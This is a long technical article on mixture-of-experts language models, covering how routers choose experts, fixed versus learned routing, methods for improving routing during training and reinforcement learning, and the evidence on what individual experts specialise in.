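A sparse model benefits from its extra parameters only if the router sends tokens to experts that improve the prediction. Balanced loads don't guarantee this, since a router could spread tokens equally across the experts while assigning them at random. The router's choices are also hard to evaluate, because the model doesn't run the rejected experts on that token, either in training or in normal use.

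### The missing signal

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out the gradient that reaches a router's scores when the softmax covers only the selected experts. For a selected expert j, it is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y)

Here C is the prediction loss for the token, sⱼ the expert's score, gⱼ its gate value, Eⱼ(x) its output and y the layer's combined output. The gradient ∇C is the direction in which changing y would raise the loss fastest. Training raises an expert's score if moving y towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. In the earlier example with two active experts, gⱼ(Eⱼ(x) − y) is −0.39 for the first and +0.39 for the second.

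This gradient is zero for an expert outside the top k. In the Switch Transformer, the scores of unselected experts do receive a gradient, but it contains no information about whether those experts would have done better.

Load balancing does not supply the missing information. Yoon and colleagues examined the common balancing losses and DeepSeek's bias method, and found that all of them depend only on token counts, scores and probabilities. These methods can make an idle expert run more often, but they cannot identify the tokens that would benefit from it. Earlier studies had found that routing changes little after the early part of training. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the missing information, since the gradient can refine a router's existing choices but cannot identify a better set of experts.

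### Routing by a fixed rule

If routers learn so little about the alternatives, a rule that involves no learning might do just as well. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, tested this with a lookup table that they drew up before training. The table assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert, so the same word always goes to the same expert, whatever the context. To keep the loads fairly even, they dealt out the most frequent tokens first, each to the emptiest expert at that point. They compared this hash routing with the Switch Transformer's learned router at equal size and computation:

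| Text | Sparse layers × experts | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, Switch | Perplexity, hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1 × 64 | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit | 1 × 128 | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit | 5 × 16 | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Mixed English | 1 × 64 | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 8,008 | 1 × 16 | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 267,739 | 1 × 16 | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

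The fixed table did better in four of the six comparisons. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, it also did better throughout training than BASE, which learns its routing by solving an assignment problem. One clear advantage of a fixed table is that each expert gets the same kinds of token throughout training. A learned router keeps changing an expert's tokens while the expert is still learning to process them.

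The choice of rule still matters. When Roller and colleagues assigned tokens by their position in the sequence, perplexity was 25.07, no better than the dense model's. Routing by the previous token instead of the current one gave 24.16. Sending similar tokens to the same expert gave 23.90, while sending them to different experts gave 23.17. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens are the ones that need fine distinctions, and that learned routers may be at a disadvantage because they tend to group such tokens together.

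They also tried routing each token by the token that comes next, which a real model would not know. Perplexity fell from 23.16 to 1.97, a drop of about 3.6 bits. They took this as a sign of how powerful routing decisions can be, but much of the gain must come from a leak like the one that occurs when experts choose their tokens. A choice among 64 experts can carry 6 bits about the next token. The gain disappeared when they routed by another model's prediction of the next token, which gave a perplexity of 25.02.

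In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) kept routing dependent on context but removed the router's trainable weights. They trained models the size of GPT-2 with eight experts in each layer, two of which ran per token. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.7 with an ordinary learned router, 27.0 with a router matrix of fixed random numbers, and 27.4 with no matrix, using eight of the numbers representing the token as the scores. Drawing fresh random scores each time gave 34.6, worse than the dense model's 33.6.

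Routing can still change when the router matrix is frozen, because the scores depend on the token's list of numbers, and the earlier layers can learn to produce lists that the matrix sends to useful experts. The results show that the router needs few or no trainable weights of its own, and that similar inputs have to reach the same experts consistently. They may also understate what a learned router can do, because Mohamud and colleagues trained without a balancing loss, and the learned router sent an average of 45 per cent of each layer's tokens to that layer's busiest expert.

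*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared router layouts in models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Some layouts chose 12 experts at once. Others chose four, updated the token and chose again, sometimes three or more times. Across five layouts, each trained from three random starting points, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. The best layout beat a frozen random router (35.03) by only about one point and a rule based on position (36.04) by about two.

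Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the layout does not determine quality, but their experiment had little room to show a difference. A dense model with the same active computation reached 34.49, in the middle of the range. The thousand experts were therefore hardly helping under any of these layouts, and the two fixed rules were worse than having no extra experts. A standard linear router, with 5.3 times as many weights for routing, reached 32.76. When Ternovtsii and Bilak gave one of their own routers that many weights, it reached 33.14, so the router's capacity mattered more than its layout. Trained experts are not interchangeable, even when different layouts give similar quality. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one well-chosen expert cut the probability of words about time by about a third, while blocking a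 random one had no effect.

One of the largest open models has since adopted fixed rules for some of its layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few sparse layers route each token by a hash of its identity, where DeepSeek-V3 had dense layers. The later layers still use learned routers. This division makes sense because a token's numbers hold little beyond its identity in the first layers, so a router has little else to use. In the models of Mohamud and colleagues, the first two layers used only about two of their eight experts, whichever router they had. Nobody has published a comparison of learned and fixed routing for the deeper layers of a model this large.

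### Trying the rejected experts

Perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues examined individual routing decisions. They had a trained model solve difficult mathematics problems and kept only solutions with correct answers. At each token in these solutions, they replaced the experts the router had selected in one layer with another set of the same size, recalculated the gate values, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They compared the probabilities the model gave the actual next token with each set of experts.

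Yoon and colleagues tried 32 alternative sets of experts for every token. To draw each set, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores, added random noise to the scores, and selected the top k. The alternatives therefore contained only experts that the router had scored fairly highly. They called a token "confident" if the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability above 90 per cent, "fragile" if the average was 50 per cent or below, and "ambiguous" if it was in between.

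In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that runs 8 of 128 experts, 79 per cent of tokens were confident. The router's choice was the best of the 33 sets for about half of them, and it hardly mattered, since the best set raised the probability only from 99.6 to 99.8 per cent. On ambiguous tokens, 14 per cent of the total, the best set raised it from 77.9 to 88.9 per cent. The differences were largest on the fragile tokens, and three other models showed the same pattern:

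| Model | Fragile tokens | Router's choice was best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best set | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

Averaged over all tokens, the gap in Qwen's last layer is about 3 percentage points. On fragile tokens, the gap was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11.4 and 12.8 points, than in the last. It was about the same size as in the main test on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Fragile tokens are few, but earlier research suggests that a small number of uncertain tokens often decides whether a chain of reasoning succeeds.

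These gaps are an upper limit on what better routing could achieve, and the achievable gain is probably well below it, because the experiment picks the best of 33 sets after the next token is known, while the router has to choose before. Suppose a model gives "so" and "then" similar probabilities as the next word. Some sets will make "so" more likely and others "then", and whichever word the model wrote, a set that made it more likely will look like the better choice. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the actual token may have been a lucky draw.

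The low rate of best choices is also weak evidence that the routers choose badly. Qwen's router picked the best of 33 sets 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent expected by chance. But the other sets were random variations on the router's own choice, so that choice sat near the middle of the group and was unlikely to be the best or the worst. It was among the ten best sets for 36.7 per cent of fragile tokens, slightly more often than the 30 per cent expected by chance. OLMoE's was among them for 59 per cent. On fragile tokens, most of these routers do little better than an average pick from their own shortlists, but the experiment does not show that they do worse.

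A better test is whether a router can learn to make the better choices without knowing the next token. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. Whenever a sampled set of experts predicted a hard token better than the router's current choice, the training raised the scores of experts that were only in the sampled set and lowered the scores of those that were only in the current choice.

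With the new router, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B solved slightly more competition problems when they had several attempts at each, and for some numbers of attempts the difference was larger than the statistical uncertainty. Some of the misrouting is therefore correctable without changing any expert. The evidence on how this came about is mixed. When Yoon and colleagues tested the new router on the old solutions, its choice was the best set for 1.9 per cent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6, but the average probability it gave to the actual next token fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent. (The two groups of fragile tokens were not exactly the same.)

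### Repairing the choice during training

Several methods try to give the router a better signal during training. The most radical removes the need to choose between experts. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* proposed a layer in which each expert processes weighted averages of all the input tokens instead of individual tokens. Small changes in the router's scores then cause only small changes in the averages, so the layer's output has no jumps and every score receives a gradient. But an average over all tokens includes later ones, so the method does not suit a model that writes text from left to right.

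ReMoE, a 2025 design, keeps tokens separate and replaces top-k selection with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Every expert with a positive score runs, and its score serves as its weight. An expert whose score rises past zero joins with a weight close to zero, so the output does not jump. The number of active experts varies, so a separate control keeps the average low. However, the prediction error still provides no training signal about experts with negative scores.

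Other methods estimate the signal. DenseMixer runs every expert during training and uses all their outputs to correct the router, which loses much of the computational saving during training. DefaultMoE avoids this extra computation by substituting an approximation for the output of each expert that did not run.

Zhao and colleagues instead let the router try alternatives at random during training. Their method, ProbMoE, converts each score into the odds that an expert is switched on and considers only combinations with exactly k experts on. With the scores from the earlier example (2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0) and k = 2, the router would select the first two experts 57 per cent of the time, and the third expert would run 33 per cent of the time. These probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so training can use their derivatives in place of the missing derivative of the selection. A formula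 gives the probabilities exactly, without listing every combination. After training, the model uses the most probable combination, which is the ordinary top k.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning two existing models, or training them further on particular tasks. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion. The table gives averages over five tasks: mathematics, law, translation, programming and summarising. Scoring methods differ between tasks, so the averages are only a rough guide.

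| Method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Router frozen | 29.9 | 38.5 |
| Conventional top-k training | 31.1 | 36.9 |
| ReMoE (ReLU gates) | not tested | 29.5 |
| DefaultMoE (approximated outputs) | not tested | 35.6 |
| DenseMixer (all experts run) | 33.4 | 38.9 |
| ProbMoE (random combinations) | 34.6 | 41.3 |

ProbMoE gained about 3.5 and 4.4 points over conventional training. The gains varied by task, with none on Qwen's mathematics task and 9 points on translation. Conventional training of Qwen's router did worse on average than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that the usual gradient can be a poor guide when there is little training data.

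The low scores of ReMoE and DefaultMoE are weak evidence of how well those methods work as intended, because both are designed for training a model from scratch and here they replaced the router of a finished one. Zhao and colleagues also took the results for the competing methods from DenseMixer's developers instead of running them again. Zhao and colleagues leave training from scratch with ProbMoE to future work, so it is unknown whether its advantage would hold there.

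Another approach changes the function that turns scores into weights. Softmax gives every expert a positive weight, while sparsemax and similar functions can give some experts a weight of exactly zero. If the top two experts score 2.0 and 1.0, sparsemax gives all the weight to the first, because it drops the second whenever the gap is 1 or more. In principle, the number of experts used could then vary to suit each token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) compares softmax with three such functions in models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. None of the three predicted text better than softmax. In the larger models, the loss was 3.232 with softmax and between 3.240 and 3.244 with the others, a difference too small to rank the functions from single runs.

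The routers adapted to whichever function they had. With 1.5-entmax, one of the three, the router learned scores so close together that 99.95 per cent of tokens still used both selected experts. When Brogueira and colleagues ran eight experts per token in models trained with two, the loss rose by 0.58 with softmax but only 0.02 with sparsemax, which gave most of the extra experts a weight of zero. Sparsemax therefore lets a model tolerate a change in the number of experts after training, but it does not improve the router's choices.

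The last kind of repair gives the router more information. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, built a router that also uses similar tokens just before the current one and the token representations from earlier layers. They report that perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 46.96 with a standard router to 25.98 in a model with about 35 million parameters, and that loss fell from 5.29 to 1.10 bits per character in a model with about 16 billion.

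These comparisons are not convincing, because the standard models did implausibly badly. Predicting English text from letter frequencies alone takes a little over 4 bits per character, less than the 5.29 of the 16-billion-parameter model. In Huang and colleagues' test of the method's components, the standard small model had a perplexity of 29.09, not 46.96, and the new router lowered it to 27.84. That gain of about 4 per cent, in a very small model, is the more credible estimate.

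### When the choice changes during reinforcement learning

A router's choices must also stay stable, particularly in reinforcement learning, the stage at which companies train language models to reason and use tools. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

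Writing answers takes a long time, so the program usually makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Under a rule called clipping, the program ignores a token if its ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction that training is pushing it.

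A small update changes these probabilities only slightly in a dense model, but in a sparse model it can also change which experts run. If the third expert in the earlier example scores slightly higher than the second and replaces it, outputting 1 where the second output 5, the layer's output drops from 3.54 to 2.46, although the scores hardly changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token. If one selection in a hundred changed, about four of those 384 would be different for an average token. The ratios then reflect switches between experts as well as what the model has learned.

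*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that the experts active for the same answer can change significantly after one or more updates, which can prevent GRPO from converging properly. The team's first remedy, Routing Replay, records which experts ran under the old weights and uses them again to calculate the new probabilities, so that the same experts produce both probabilities in GRPO's ratio of new to old. With replay, GRPO trained the team's sparse model normally. But storing the choices takes memory and adds traffic between processors, and reusing them can limit how much of the model's capacity training can use.

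The team then proposed a method that does without replay, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (π_new(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1/n)

Here π is the probability the model gives the complete answer, and n is the answer's length in tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clipping then keeps or ignores the whole answer. If 10 tokens in an answer of 1,000 fall to a tenth of their old probability and the rest stay the same, GRPO gets ten ratios of 0.1, while GSPO gets a single ratio of 0.977.

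*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes the method's stability on sparse models to this averaging. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) is more doubtful, noting that extreme token ratios may still dominate the result. Their effect is smaller in longer answers. One token whose probability falls to a millionth of its old value lowers the averaged ratio to 0.87 in an answer of 100 tokens, but only to 0.986 in one of 1,000.

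GSPO uses the averaged ratio both to weight each answer's contribution and to decide which answers to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with and without the weighting, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that clipping whole answers accounts for most of GSPO's effect. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model and one dataset. GSPO has remained in use, for example in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews and gives stable routing as a reason for choosing it.

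A router can choose different experts even when the weights stay the same. Companies usually generate the answers with serving software built for speed and calculate the gradients with separate training software. The two may add the same numbers in a different order, and because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ in the last digits. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) studies this effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the outputs of a token's six experts can be added in 720 different orders. A tiny difference in one layer's output can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher in the next layer, and the training software then runs an expert that the serving software didn't use for that token. Replay can correct this too, if the serving software saves its choices of experts and the training software reuses them.

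DeepSeek-V4's developers removed the discrepancy by writing software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and serving, regardless of which other requests the processor is handling. This prevents rounding from changing a token's experts, but updates to the weights can still change them. Neither can do so in the first few layers, where hash routing chooses experts from the token's identity alone. DeepSeek trained the specialised models from which it built the final V4 with GRPO, which corrects the ratio token by token, so this approach can work for very large sparse models.

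## What do the experts specialise in?

The router in a sparse model selects experts for each token separately, and many of the tokens in a legal judgment are words like "the" and "of", which are also common in mathematics. The experts therefore may not divide by subject, with one for mathematics and another for law, even though the word "expert" suggests that they do.

The popular picture combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

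- Routing correlates with subject: legal text reaches some experts more often than other text does.
- People can describe an expert: someone who has read its description can predict which tokens it will receive.
- An expert is necessary for a task: without it, the model does worse on that task and about as well as before on others.

One of these can hold without the others. Kimi-VL, for example, lost little when experimenters switched off its image-only experts.

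### Words rather than subjects

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues examined three experts in the half of a translation model that processes English. For each expert, they sorted the words in a training batch by gate value and printed the ten highest with their neighbouring words. The first list was about research and innovation. The second had the article "a" in phrases like "plays a critical" and "assume a leadership". The third contained mostly words for speed, such as "rapidly" and "fastest", but also "static conditions" and "volatile organic".

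Shazeer and colleagues concluded that experts become highly specialised by syntax, meaning or both. Their table is thin evidence for so broad a claim. It covers three of the 2,048 experts and lists ten words for each, though an expert could receive about a thousand per batch. The listed words are those with the highest gate values, and they may be much more alike than the rest. In 2022, Zoph and colleagues found specialisation only in the half of their model that reads the input. Those experts mostly specialised in types of word, such as punctuation, articles and verbs.

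In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether experts specialise by subject. They ran Mixtral 8x7B on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and counted how often each expert ran in the first, middle and last layers. The counts were very similar for scientific papers from ArXiv, medical abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics exercises stood out, and the difference was slight. Jiang and colleagues attributed it to the exercises' artificial and narrow language. The ArXiv papers also contain mathematics but did not stand out.

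The model did route some individual words consistently. The word "self" in Python code often went to one expert, as did "Question" in English text, and the spaces that indent code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, the first-choice expert stayed the same from one token to the next 24 to 28 per cent of the time, against the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. In the first layer, the figure was only about 14 per cent.

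Subject specialists are hard to find in Mixtral, though, because it runs two of eight experts per layer. An evenly loaded expert therefore processes a quarter of all tokens, too many for it to handle only a subject like philosophy. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that runs four of 32 experts, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by the part's share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means that the part is as common among the expert's tokens as in the whole sample. Some experts had high ratios for computer code or ArXiv papers, but most ratios were close to 1 in all three layers they plotted.

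In both models, routing correlates only weakly with subject as the Pile's categories define it. This partly results from training. Experts specialise much more by domain when the balancing loss is calculated over the global batch, and designers can also train experts on separate subjects before joining them.

### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Illusion of Specialization* and argue that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. They examined three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, the humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's softmax over all the experts at the last token. They averaged these values within each domain and compared the experts with the highest averages.

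They measure overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two domains share seven of their top eight experts, nine experts appear in all, and the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. Identical sets have a similarity of 1. Two random sets of eight from 64 experts would share one on average, for a similarity of about 0.07.

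They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert receives all of it. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the coefficient that would result if the router divided all the weight equally among only as many experts as run on one token. This value is calculated from the number of experts.

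| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Average Jaccard similarity | Lowest | Gini coefficient | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

An average overlap of 0.87 means that two domains typically share seven or all eight of their top eight experts. Wang and colleagues call the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert must rank in the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains, and no other candidate may beat it on both average rank and consistency. Committees had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts out of 64 received 70.5 per cent of the weight.

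The Gini coefficients add little to this. Choosing 8 experts out of 64 is unequal by design, and all three coefficients are only slightly above the yardstick. The yardstick rises from 0.88 to 0.94 for Qwen because it runs 8 experts out of 128 instead of 64, so its higher coefficient is little evidence for Wang and colleagues' inference that a larger pool of experts strengthens the dominance of a few.

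A more serious problem is that the measurement comes from the last token. Multiple-choice questions share a format, and at the last token the model has to produce an answer, whatever the domain. If the prompts also end in the same words, the last token itself is identical. Mixtral sent repeated words like "Question" to the same expert, so a large overlap at this position is to be expected even if the tokens that carry the legal or medical content go to different experts. The concentration also cannot hold for text in general, because a model that gave four of its 64 experts most of the weight on all tokens would be close to router collapse.

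Wang and colleagues ran a second test on ordinary web text, with 100 samples in each of ten languages. They used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and compared groups of languages instead of subjects. Small committees appeared again, with between 12 and 66 per cent of the weight, which they take as evidence that the multiple-choice format was not responsible. But the members were mostly different. In six of the 14 layers they report, the web-text committee shares no member with the MMLU committee, and in the other eight it shares exactly one. Eight shared members out of 28 is well above the one expected by chance, so a few experts seem prominent in both settings. Most committee members, however, change with the kind of text or the position in it.

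To find out whether the committees matter, Wang and colleagues blocked them in one layer at a time. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent when they blocked the committee in the second sparse layer, and to 3 per cent when they blocked the one in the last. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3 per cent to between 33 and 38 per cent. However, removing the most heavily weighted experts at the point where the model answers would probably do damage in any case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare blocking the committees with blocking other experts, chosen at random or matched for how often they run. With the last layer's committee blocked, about 5 per cent of the answers the model gave were correct, whereas guessing among four options would achieve 25 per cent, so the model lost more than its knowledge of the subjects.

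The study is good evidence that routing at the end of a multiple-choice question hardly depends on the question's subject. It is much weaker evidence about how the words inside the question are routed. In a small case study, Wang and colleagues also found that committee members repeatedly received words like "which", "suppose" and "the", while chemical symbols and financial terms went to many different experts depending on context.

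### Unrelated features in one expert

An expert that does not match a subject may still specialise in something. Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more fine-grained patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. They distinguish the domain specialisation hypothesis, in which an expert's patterns belong together, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, from the superposed specialisation hypothesis, in which the patterns are largely unrelated.

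To test this, they needed a way to identify the patterns. The individual numbers that represent a token are hard to interpret, because a network usually represents more features than it has numbers. It gives each feature its own combination of numbers, and these combinations overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to undo this. Its first half expands the token's list of numbers into a much longer one, with 32,768 entries for OLMoE, and sets all but the 32 largest to zero. Its second half has to reconstruct the original list from those 32. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as the names of electronic components. These entries serve as the features.

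Lasy and colleagues first checked that the features contain the information the router uses. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether an expert would run on a token, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of predicted runs that were correct with the share of actual runs that were predicted. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers scored 0.30 using only the token's identity and 0.73 using the features. In OLMoE, the scores were 0.56 and 0.74. The word patterns found in the early inspections therefore explain only part of the routing, particularly in gpt-oss-20b, where context matters a great deal.

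Lasy and colleagues then looked for the features that contribute most to an expert's selection. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k = 2, the second expert is selected by a margin of 0.9, the difference between its score of 1.0 and the highest unselected score, 0.1. They estimated how much each feature contributes to this margin and kept the 20 best predictors for each expert. A language model described every feature from examples, and a program sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

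If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. They fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random collection of features, but closer to a random collection than to a single domain. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components like diodes and resistors.

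The exact counts depend on choices in the method. A subject as broad as medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters, so an expert with a count above 1 could still specialise in a broad domain, though a count of 11 makes that unlikely. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If some were much larger than others, random picks would fall into fewer clusters, and the experts' advantage in coherence would be smaller. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert, to isolate what distinguishes the experts. If several experts respond to the same medical features, this rule divides those features among them and may make each expert look more mixed than it is.

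### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect such mixtures. The first is that an expert has a limited number of hidden units, and features that often occur together would interfere with one another by needing those units at the same time. Bruises and diodes rarely come up in the same context, so an expert can use the same units for both with little confusion. The hash-routing experiments of Roller and colleagues fit this argument, since their models predicted text better when similar tokens went to different experts.

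The second reason is load balancing. A balancing loss that covers only a few documents at a time works against specialisation by subject, as the results of global-batch balancing suggest. The strength of this effect depends on how much text the loss covers. OLMoE trains on batches of 4 million tokens, which would include a wide range of subjects, so the argument applies to it only if the loss is calculated on much smaller portions of each batch.

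Lasy and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without these pressures, so both explanations are plausible but untested in their experiments. They also suggest that tokens with unrelated meanings may share an expert because they need similar processing.

### How well can people describe an expert?

A description of an expert that handles many unrelated patterns can still be accurate if it lists those patterns. RouterInterp, the method that gives the paper its name, produces such lists. For each of the 45 features that best predict an expert's selection, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert ran and some where it did not. A language model then writes a description of when the expert runs. A second language model uses the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert.

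The average F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens that most often reach the expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. Not all of the improvement comes from the sparse autoencoder, because a language model given whole passages without any features scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

A score of 0.49 means the descriptions are informative but far from complete. In one version of the test, they matched 64 per cent of the passages that had reached the expert, and 47 per cent of the passages they matched had actually reached it. The descriptions also grow longer with each added feature. The results support the claim that people can describe experts, but only well enough to predict part of what reaches them. They do not show what an expert does with its tokens or whether the model would perform worse without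 it.

### Blocking single experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested necessity directly in their small models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Each expert has only one hidden unit, so it responds to one pattern in its input and adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled up or down, to the output. Multiplying this list by the matrix the model uses to choose words shows which words the expert makes more likely. For one expert, these were "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and for another, the names of European capitals.

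Even among experts this simple, clear specialists were a minority. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for each of the 8,192 experts. For about 15 per cent of them, the words belonged to a single category. Another 8 per cent turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into endings, and 12 per cent collected very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65 per cent were moderately mixed.

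Blocking the expert for time words made those words less likely, and blocking an expert for places reduced the probability of place names by 23 per cent. Rewriting the place expert's output reduced that probability by 46 per cent without affecting unrelated prompts. In a prompt about a patient with a serious diagnosis, disabling one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

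By contrast, blocking an expert for number words had no measurable effect, and blocking one for connecting words like "moreover" had almost none. The router rarely selected these experts for the test prompts. Their descriptions may have been accurate, but the predictions being tested did not depend on these experts.

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a random one would almost never have been running anyway. A fairer comparison would block another expert that was active on the same prompt. The effects on particular kinds of word are still good evidence that some single experts matter for specific predictions. This may not hold in large models, because the models tested were very small, learned only from Wikipedia text, and used experts with one hidden unit instead of hundreds or thousands.

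### Languages

Routing follows the language of a text much more clearly than its subject. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reading test that contains the same 900 questions in many languages, so differences in routing must come from the language. The model used similar experts for related languages and for those with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian, or Chinese and Japanese.

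Languages shared the most experts in the middle layers and the fewest in the early and late ones. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) describes its results as largely confirming this pattern, which Bandarkar and others had already reported. One explanation is that the early layers interpret words in a particular language and the late layers produce them, while the middle layers' work depends less on the language.

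Chen and colleagues tested this by blocking experts that they call exclusive to a language. The term is stronger than the definition. An expert qualifies if a language accounts for more than 40 per cent of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text, in a comparison of ten languages. Others can account for more than half. They blocked all of a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers out of 48, and gave the model school mathematics problems in that language. The table also gives the share of responses written in the right language:

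| Language | Correct, nothing blocked | Correct, early blocked | Correct, middle blocked | Correct, late blocked | Right language, nothing blocked | Right language, late blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 12.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
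| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Chen and colleagues found that without its early experts, the model could hardly solve problems in Swahili and kept misreading the conditions of a problem. Without its late French experts, it solved French problems as well as before but almost never answered in French. The model therefore needs those experts to write French, but not to do the mathematics. Blocking the middle experts made little difference in most languages.

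This is the strongest evidence of necessity in a large model, but it concerns groups of experts spread over five layers, so it does not show that any single expert is necessary. The groups also differ in size. Languages like German and French have very few exclusive experts, so blocking those experts removes less of the network, which may partly explain why their mathematics scores hardly changed.

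The groups each serve more than one language. Blocking Bengali's early experts also lowered the Swahili score from 54.8 to 34.4 per cent, and blocking Swahili's lowered the Bengali score from 84.8 to 72.8 per cent. German and English scores stayed about the same when the Bengali experts were blocked, so the damage was limited to certain languages. Bengali and Swahili are unrelated, but both are rare in training text. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) likewise found that expert preferences in a bilingual model were not exclusive. The model favoured experts 1 and 3 for grammar test items and experts 3 to 5 for syntax items.

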